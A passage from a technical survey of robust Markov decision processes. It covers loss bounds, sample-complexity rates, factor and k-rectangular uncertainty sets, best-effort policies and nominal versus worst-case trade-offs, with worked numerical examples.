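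The problem is NP-hard, and its solution may have to be a randomised policy. In one example, no deterministic policy guarantees any improvement, but tossing a coin between two actions guarantees an improvement of 1/2. Petrik and colleagues therefore approximate the problem by treating the baseline's transitions as exactly known, which leaves an ordinary robust problem. This approximation improved on the baseline even with few samples, averaged over 40 runs on a grid that imitates customers using a website, while the policy that trusted the simulator could be much worse than the baseline.

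### Grouping states

The same argument helps when the error comes from a simplified value function. State aggregation divides the states into groups and gives every state in a group the same value and action. It is a linear approximation whose features are group memberships. Let $v$ be the true value function of the best policy that acts the same way throughout each group, and suppose that some function that is constant on each group is within $e$ of $v$ at every state.

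Ordinary aggregation, which averages over the states in a group with fixed weights, can fall short of that best policy by as much as $4\gamma e/(1-\gamma)^2$. Petrik and Subramanian, in *RAAM*, let an adversary choose the weights instead. In effect, the adversary decides which member of the group the agent is in. The bound drops to

$$\frac{2e}{1-\gamma},$$

and they show that this is tight. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.01$ the ordinary bound is 396 and the robust one is 2, out of a possible return of 100.

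The improvement again comes from ignoring the errors of bad policies. A poor policy can look good under ordinary weights because the grouping represents its values badly, but adversarial weights prevent this by ensuring that no policy's estimated return exceeds its true return. Only the best policy's approximation error therefore remains.

The constant follows from a short calculation. Let $w$ be the group-constant function within $e$ of $v$. From any state in the group, applying one step of the best policy to $w$ gives at least $v-\gamma e$, which is at least $w-(1+\gamma)e$. Repeating this step indefinitely shows that the adversary cannot push the value below $w-(1+\gamma)e/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least $v-2e/(1-\gamma)$.

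The bound leaves out the return lost because the agent must act the same way in every state of a group. No method of computing values can recover that loss. The grouping must also represent $v$ well in every state, because $e$ is the largest error over all states.

Petrik and Subramanian bound the loss using an average error instead, under two further conditions. The first, a coverage condition, is that no action leads to any state with more than $C$ times that state's probability under a fixed reference distribution. The second is that the relative frequencies of states vary by at most a factor of $D$ from policy to policy. The loss is then at most $2CD/(1-\gamma)$ times an average one-step error. $C$ can be large. For example, it is 1,000 with 1,000 states, deterministic transitions and a uniform reference distribution.

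Bounds for more general function classes usually also assume completeness, meaning that one Bellman update of any function in the class gives a function the class can at least approximately represent. The aggregation bound doesn't need this assumption because it depends on how well the groups represent a single value function.

### How many samples a robust policy needs

The simulator's error depends on how much data went into it. Petrik and colleagues give a radius that covers it with a chosen confidence. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, $N$ samples of each action in each state, and a failure probability $p$, the total variation radius is

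$$\sigma_N=\frac12\sqrt{\frac2N\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{p}}.$$

With 100 states, 4 actions, 95% confidence and 10,000 samples of each state-action pair (four million in total), $\sigma_N$ is still 0.063. At $\gamma=0.9$, the robust bound is then 11.3, which is more than the highest return any policy can achieve.

The bound is so weak because it requires an accurate estimate of all 100 probabilities in every row. Planning requires only an accurate estimate of the expected value of the next state. Analyses that exploit this instead fix a perturbation set around the true nominal model and count the samples needed to find a policy whose worst-case return is within $\xi$ of the best.

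For total variation sets, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the total number of samples is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\xi^2},$$

for small enough $\xi$, and that no method can do better. Ordinary learning needs $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\xi^2)$. A robust policy therefore needs no more data than an ordinary one, and needs less once $\sigma$ exceeds $1-\gamma$.

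This is less odd than it sounds. Wherever the agent is, the adversary can send it to the worst state with probability $\sigma$, which makes all states more alike. If $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest worst-case values, then

$$V_{\max}\le 1+\gamma(1-\sigma)V_{\max}+\gamma\sigma V_{\min},$$

and rearranging gives a span of at most $1/(1-\gamma+\gamma\sigma)$. Shi and colleagues use a slightly looser version of this limit. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$ the span is at most 9.2 instead of 100, so a sampling error in the probabilities does less harm. The robust agent needs less data because it has, in effect, stopped planning far ahead.

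Sampling error simply adds to the value gap. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ earns at least its worst-case return when nothing is perturbed, and this is within $\xi$ of the best worst-case return. Hence

$$J_0(\pi^0)-J_0(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \text{value gap}+\xi.$$

Solving the rate for $\xi$ gives its value for a fixed amount of data. The table lists these values for $\gamma=0.99$, without constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

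| σ | Largest possible value gap | ξ with 100,000 samples per pair | ξ with 10 million per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 49.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 90.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Using 100 times as much data cuts the sampling term to a tenth but does not change the value gap. At $\sigma=0.1$ the agent learns its policy most accurately, but that policy may also give up the most return for robustness.

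These rates assume that the designer can sample any action in any state. For a fixed set of historical records, Shi and colleagues replace $SA$ with 1 divided by the rarest state-action pair's share of the data. If there are 400 pairs and the rarest makes up 0.01% of the records, 25 times as much data is required.

### Sets that make learning harder

A chi-square set measures distance by the squared relative change in each probability. Here robustness can cost a lot of data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives the current rates. For a set of radius $\rho$, a sufficient number of samples is the ordinary requirement multiplied by

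$$1+\frac{\max\{\sqrt\rho,\rho\}}{1-\gamma},$$

again up to constants and logarithms. At $\rho=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$ this is about 100 times the ordinary amount, and a matching lower bound shows that the increase is unavoidable. For $\rho$ below $(1-\gamma)^2$ there is no increase. The 2023 analysis by Shi and colleagues still had an extra factor of the horizon there. In between, the upper and lower bounds differ by at most the square root of the horizon.

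Rare events explain the difference. If a bad outcome has probability $p$, a chi-square adversary can raise it to $p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$. With $\rho=1$ and $p=0.0001$, that is about 0.01, a hundredfold increase. But with 5,000 samples, there is about a 61% chance that the outcome never appears in the data. The estimated probability is then zero, and the adversary cannot raise it. In the risky and safe example at $\gamma=0.9$, the learner would estimate the risky action's worst-case return as 10 when it is 9.17. A total variation adversary adds the same $\sigma$ whether or not the outcome has appeared, so missing a rare event hardly changes the estimate.

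### When ordinary planning is accurate enough

For long-run average reward, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* gives matching upper and lower rates. They depend on $H_0$, the nominal bias span, and on $H_\sigma$, its counterpart in the robust Bellman equation. With $\xi$ now measured per step, the number of samples is of order

$$\frac{SA}{\xi^2}\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{SA}{\xi^2}\big(\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}+\sigma H_\sigma^2\big),$$

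depending on whether $\sigma H_0$ is below or above the target accuracy $\xi$.

In the first case, a designer can plan for the estimated nominal model and ignore the adversary, because some nominal optimal policy is within $\sigma H_0$ of the best worst-case performance. The paper's algorithm does this when $7\sigma H_0\le\xi$ and $H_0<H_\sigma$. If $H_\sigma$ is smaller than $H_0$, robust planning needs less data even here. With $H_0=10$ and $\sigma=0.001$, nominal planning is good enough for any target $\xi$ of 0.07 or more per step.

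In the second case, robustness can greatly increase the requirement. For example, when $H_0=10$, $H_\sigma=200$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the requirement for targets far below 0.1 is proportional to 410 for robust learning and to 10 for ordinary learning.

This does not contradict the discounted result, because the two papers use different uncertainty sets. Shi and colleagues give the adversary the same radius everywhere. Under that assumption, the argument about spans gives $H_\sigma\le1/\sigma$ whenever this limit is at least 1, and the extra term is at most $H_\sigma$. The average-reward paper allows some transitions to be certain, so $H_\sigma$ can be much larger. Knowing part of the model exactly can thus make the robust policy harder to learn, at least in the worst case.

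A designer rarely knows either span, so the paper gives a second algorithm that doesn't need them. This algorithm computes nominal and robust candidate policies for several discount factors, estimates a lower bound on each policy's worst-case reward, and keeps the policy with the highest bound. It achieves the same rates up to logarithmic factors.

### Shrinking the radius as data grow

The radius should not depend on the amount of data if it represents disturbances that will occur. But if it only covers estimation error, a fixed radius gives up return unnecessarily, because the agent keeps guarding against errors that the data have ruled out.

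In the risky and safe example, suppose the designer has watched the risky action $N$ times and never seen a diversion. For a single action with two possible outcomes, the radius formula above gives about $1.48/\sqrt N$ at 95% confidence. After 1,000 observations the radius is 0.047, so the robust policy takes the safe action and gives up 2. It switches to the risky action when the radius falls to 0.028, after about 2,800 observations. After 10,000 the radius is 0.015, and the policy gives up nothing. If the designer kept the radius at 0.047, the policy would keep giving up 2 however much data came in. Where the policy can adjust gradually and the loss grows with the square of the radius, a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ makes the loss fall as $1/N$.

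*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) proves results of this kind for both finite and continuous state spaces. The system is driven by a random disturbance whose distribution is unknown, and the perturbation set is a ball around the distribution of the observed disturbances. With a suitable radius, both the best worst-case value and the true value of the robust policy converge to the true optimum as the data grow. For a finite sample, the worst-case return is, with high probability, a lower bound on the robust policy's true return.

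Planning on the observed distribution alone lacks the second guarantee. Ramani gives a counterexample in which, above a certain confidence level, the predicted value is too optimistic at every sample size. Robust planning gives the designer a forecast to rely on, which is a practical argument for it even where it does not raise the return.

The choice of distance has to suit the type of disturbance. If the disturbance has a continuous distribution, the total variation distance between that distribution and the empirical one is always 1, because a finite sample puts all its probability on finitely many points. A total variation ball around the empirical distribution therefore can't contain the true distribution if its radius is below 1. The Wasserstein distance between the two does shrink as the sample grows, though slowly when the disturbance has many dimensions.

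Ramani also considers a policy deployed where the disturbances differ from those in the data. The loss bound then has a statistical part, which typically vanishes as the sample grows, and a part due to the mismatch, which does not. A designer who expects a mismatch should let the radius shrink toward the mismatch's expected size but not below it.

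## How the shape of the perturbation set and the choice among robust policies change the loss

The radius of a perturbation set limits how much each transition probability can change, but it doesn't determine which ones can change together, so two sets with the same radius can lead to very different losses. The loss also depends on which policy the designer chooses, because equally robust policies may have different returns, and a slightly less robust policy may have a much higher return.

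### Errors with a common cause

In a rectangular set, the adversary can choose the worst perturbation for every state at once. This is often impossible when the errors have a common cause, because a change that does harm in one state may help in another.

Suppose a drone flies out and back repeatedly and earns 1 for every leg it starts. On each leg it crashes with probability 0.03, after which it earns nothing. At $\gamma=0.9$ its return is 7.87. Wind can change the crash probability by up to 0.03 on either leg. A rectangular set lets the adversary raise it to 0.06 on both legs, which would require the wind to reverse every time the drone does, and the return falls to 6.49. But a steady wind that raises the crash probability on the way out lowers it by the same amount on the way back. The worst steady wind makes the probability 0.06 on the way out and 0 on the way back, which reduces the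 return only to 7.74.

If the owner can sell the drone for 7 before the first flight and the radius is 0.03, a designer who plans with the rectangular set sells it and gives up 0.87 of nominal return, while one who plans for steady winds keeps it and gives up none.

Errors may also be rare. Grand-Clément describes a model in which the adversary can depart from the nominal transitions at most $k$ times. If each departure diverts the agent with probability 0.05 in the earlier example of a risky action and a safe one, the risky action's worst-case return is 9.55 for $k=1$, 9.17 for $k=2$ and 8.11 for $k=6$. The safe action returns 8, so the robust policy gives up nothing until $k=7$, when it switches to the safe action and gives up 2. Without a limit on departures, it switches as soon as the diversion probability exceeds 0.028. *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (2016) generalises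 this limit and keeps the problem tractable by enlarging the state.

### Shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, link the states through a small number of shared factors. Their motivating case is medical. A patient's genetics may affect how every stage of a disease develops, so an error in one transition probability should come with related errors in the others. The probability of moving to state $s'$ is

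$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_i u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s').$$

Each factor $w_i$ is a distribution over next states. The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, nonnegative and sum to 1. The adversary changes the factors, and changing one alters every transition that uses it.

Without further restrictions, this model can represent any perturbation set, so it is intractable in general. Goyal and Grand-Clément therefore let the adversary choose each factor independently. They show that an efficient algorithm can then find a robust policy, and that this policy can be deterministic.

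They tested the model on a machine that passes through eight stages of wear. It earns 20 per period in the first seven stages and nothing in the last. At each stage the operator can wait or repair. A normal repair period earns 18 and a long one 10, and the discount factor is 0.8. They fitted 12 factors to the nominal transition probabilities and compared the factor set with a rectangular one. Each probability could change by at most $\tau$, in the factors for the first set and in the transitions for the second. Returns in the table are scaled so that the best nominal return is 100, and each robust policy's worst case is taken over that policy's own set.

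| τ | Factor-robust: nominal | Factor-robust: worst case | Rectangular-robust: nominal | Rectangular-robust: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100.00 | 94.40 | 99.28 | 91.90 |
| 0.07 | 100.00 | 92.21 | 98.53 | 89.09 |
| 0.09 | 100.00 | 90.04 | 97.81 | 86.62 |

The factor-robust policy was identical to the nominal policy at all three radii, so it neither lost nominal return nor improved the worst case. At $\tau=0.09$, the rectangular-robust policy gave up 2.19 of nominal return and raised the worst-case return over the rectangular set by only 1.16, from the nominal policy's 85.46. Its average return was also lower than the nominal policy's when Goyal and Grand-Clément drew 10,000 random models around the nominal model. It averaged 97.7 against 99.9 when the random errors came from shared factors, and 95.8 against 97.6 when they were independent.

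### Why the links between states did not matter in this test

Goyal and Grand-Clément conclude that factor sets are less conservative. Grand-Clément's later notes show that if rewards do not depend on the next state, every policy without memory has the same worst-case return over a factor set as over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This implies that the links between states cannot explain why factor sets are less conservative.

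This is because a next state has the same value wherever the agent comes from. The adversary wants each factor to put as much probability as possible on low-value states, and the version of a factor that does this best is the most damaging one for every transition that uses it. Unlike the steady wind, shared factors never force the adversary to choose between harming one state and harming another.

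Rewards in the machine test depend only on the current state, so the result applies, and the two sets must differ in how far they let individual transitions move. The total absolute change in a factor was at most $\sqrt{10}\,\tau$, or about $3.2\tau$, so the same limit holds for any transition built from the factors. The rectangular set allowed a total of $\sqrt{20}\,\tau$, or about $4.5\tau$, for the two actions in a state together. If a policy always takes the same action in a state, the adversary can apply all of this change to that action, which gives it up to 1.41 times as much change. The nominal policy's fragility gap was 1.46 to 1.48 times as large over the rectangular set, close to that ratio.

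Randomising between the actions forces the adversary to split its budget, which probably explains why the rectangular-robust policy randomised in every experiment.

In a second test, a doctor chooses among three drug doses for patients in six states of health. The factor-robust policy gave up no return at $\tau=0.05$ and 7.08 at both 0.07 and 0.09, while the rectangular-robust policy gave up 8.52, 8.65 and 10.44 at the same three values. At $\tau=0.07$, the factor-robust policy improved its worst-case return by only 0.55 and the rectangular-robust policy by 7.02, each measured over its own perturbation set. The rectangular set therefore led to a larger loss at every $\tau$, but at 0.07 it also gave more worst-case improvement per unit of return lost.

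Sets that restrict the adversary across states are usually harder to work with. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, find that only sets in which the adversary chooses independently in each state are tractable in full generality. If rewards depend on the next state, even one factor shared across states can make a policy's worst-case return NP-hard to compute. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines sets that are rectangular in some states and use shared factors in the rest. Grand-Clément shows that these sets also have the same worst cases as larger rectangular sets when rewards don't depend on the next state, and suggests that using the rectangular sets directly may be easier.

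### Robust policies that tie

Policies with the same worst-case return can have different nominal returns, so the loss from robustness may depend on which of them is chosen, even when the perturbation set is fixed.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example. The agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one with a reward of 1 per step, where it has a 50% chance of falling back at each step. One action reaches the rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is zero and every policy returns nothing, so all policies are equally robust. If the nominal value of $\xi$ is 0.25 and $\gamma=0.9$, always taking the first action returns 2.90 and always taking the second returns 4.50. A robust algorithm could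 choose either policy, and choosing the first gives up 1.60 in nominal return without improving the worst case.

Abate and colleagues call a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well in every model in the set and strictly better in some model. In the example, only the policy that always takes the second action is best-effort. They prove that a policy that is both robust and best-effort exists whenever the adversary chooses independently in each state.

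Their method starts with ordinary robust value iteration. If only one policy is robust, it is also best-effort, because any policy that beat it in this sense would have at least as good a worst case. If several policies tie, the method runs value iteration again among them for the most favourable model in the set. If a tie remains, it keeps the policies whose values rise fastest as the transitions out of each state move away from the worst model towards the best one. From these, it keeps the policies whose values are rising most slowly at the best model, because their values were higher just before that point.

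These comparisons work because the value in a state is a ratio of two linear functions of that state's own transition probabilities when the other transitions are fixed. Along a straight line between two models, the values at both ends and the slope at one end determine such a ratio. Two policies that match in all three therefore have the same value along the whole line. The theorem also requires, as a technical condition, that the line pass through the interior of the state's set.

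The tie-break takes little computation. Abate and colleagues tested it on grid worlds where the agent could make every move in two ways, one with a fixed probability of slipping and one that might slip less often but never more. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing decision models, tended to choose whichever action came first in the input file. On a grid with 10,000 states, it chose the best-effort action in 21% of states when that action came last and in 85% when it came first. A second round of value iteration raised the share to 100% and added about six seconds to a run of about 50 seconds. If the slipping probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, choosing the action that slips more often would raise the average time per move from 1.11 steps to 1.25.

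A best-effort policy does not always have the highest nominal return among the robust ones. Suppose two actions each give a reward of 10 if they succeed. The first succeeds with probability 0.9 under the nominal model and between 0.5 and 0.9 across the perturbation set. The second succeeds with probability 0.6 under the nominal model and between 0.5 and 1 across the set. Both have a worst-case return of 5, and both are best-effort. The method picks the second action because its best case is better, and so gives up 3 in nominal return. A designer who wants to minimise the loss can instead run the second round of value iteration with the nominal model, which picks the first action.

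Ties also occur when the set contains just a few models. In a two-model example from Grand-Clément, every robust policy returns 1 in the first model, but their returns in the second range from 1 to 2. The best possible return in the second model is 4. If that model is the nominal one, the loss from robustness ranges from 2 to 3, depending on which robust policy the designer uses.

### The curve between nominal and worst-case return

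A designer may also accept a slightly lower worst-case return in exchange for a higher nominal one. Xu and Mannor compute all the efficient compromises, meaning policies whose nominal return cannot rise without a fall in their worst-case return. They give the nominal return a weight $\mu$ between 0 and 1, and maximise

$$\mu J_0(\pi)+(1-\mu)J_U(\pi).$$

When only the rewards are uncertain, this is a linear programme. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The possible values of $x$ form a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. With nominal rewards $r_0$ and a set $\mathcal R$ of possible rewards, the problem becomes

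$$\max_x\Big\{\mu\sum_{s,a} r_0(s,a)\,x(s,a)+(1-\mu)\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\Big\}.$$

If the rewards in each state also lie in a polytope, independently of other states, linear programming duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum over additional variables. The problem then becomes a single linear programme whose constraints do not involve $\mu$. As $\mu$ changes, the optimum stays at one corner of the feasible set over a range of values, then moves to a neighbouring corner. Xu and Mannor's algorithm follows these moves from one end of the curve to the other. Its worst-case running time is exponential, but it usually works well.

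One example small enough to solve by hand has one state, three actions and $\gamma=0.9$. The actions have nominal rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0.85 per step. The adversary can lower the first reward to 0.6 and the second to 0.8, but it can't change the third.

| Weight μ on nominal return | Best action | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | Third | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 1/3 to 0.8 | Second | 9.5 | 8 |
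| 0.8 to 1 | First | 10 | 6 |

Mixing two neighbouring actions gives the points between these corners. For example, choosing the first or second action by coin toss at each step has a nominal return of 9.75 and a worst-case return of 7. Always choosing the second action gives up 0.5 of nominal return and raises the worst-case return by 2, compared with always choosing the first. The fully robust policy gives up 1.5 of nominal return in total, but its worst-case return is only 0.5 higher than the second action's.

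This pattern of diminishing returns holds whenever only rewards are uncertain, because the worst case of a mixture of policies is never worse than the average of their worst cases. In Xu and Mannor's machine-maintenance problem, the robust policy raises the nominal cost by 1.97 and lowers the worst-case cost by 3.60. Some compromise policy must therefore lower the worst-case cost by at least half as much while raising the nominal cost by half as much.

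### Compromises that need memory

Uncertain transitions make the curve much harder to compute. Xu and Mannor show this with an example in which the agent makes at most one decision. The agent first goes to state A or state B with equal probability. A leads to a reward of 10 under the nominal model, but to a decision state under the worst model. B always leads to that decision state. There the agent chooses between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble that yields 8 nominally and 4 in the worst case.

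If the designer gives nominal and worst-case return equal weight, the best compromise depends on how the agent reached the decision state. An agent that arrives from A must be in a bad model, since the nominal model never leads from A to this state. Only the worst case matters, so the agent should take the certain 5. An agent that arrives from B could be in either model. Across the two cases, the gamble totals $8+4=12$ and the certain reward $5+5=10$, so the agent should gamble.

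| Policy in the decision state | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Always gamble | 9 | 4 |
| Gamble only after B | 9 | 4.5 |
| Always take the certain reward | 7.5 | 5 |

Memory improves the worst-case return from 4 to 4.5 without lowering the nominal return. A policy without memory would have to toss a coin in the decision state to reach 4.5, which would lower its nominal return by 0.75.

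The set in this example is rectangular, and the fully robust policy, which always takes the certain reward, needs no memory. Only the compromise policies need memory, because they average over two models that assign different probabilities to the same history. Xu and Mannor conclude that the trade-off may be intractable in general when transitions are uncertain. According to Grand-Clément, a related problem is NP-hard, that of finding the policy with the highest average return over two known models with different transitions.

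### What the radius leaves out

A bound that depends only on the radius and the discount factor has to hold for the most damaging set of that size. For the drone, with $\sigma=0.03$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the total variation bound on the loss is 2.13. The actual loss is 0.87 with the rectangular set and zero with steady winds.

Some kinds of structure are easy to include in the bound. If the adversary can depart from the nominal model at most $k$ times, the recursion for transition errors stops after $k$ steps, and the value gap is at most

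$$\frac{\gamma\sigma\,\mathrm{span}(V_0)}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\gamma^k),$$

where $V_0$ is the nominal optimal value function. For $k=6$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is about 6% of the bound without the limit. When no such formula is available, a designer can use the smallest rectangular set that contains the real one. Enlarging a set can only lower the best worst-case return, so the value gap of the larger set also limits the loss for the smaller one.

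A larger perturbation set does not always increase the loss. In the earlier example of reward errors, the adversary could lower only the better action's reward, and the robust policy gave up 0.49. Letting the adversary lower both rewards by the same amount would enlarge the set but reduce the loss to zero.
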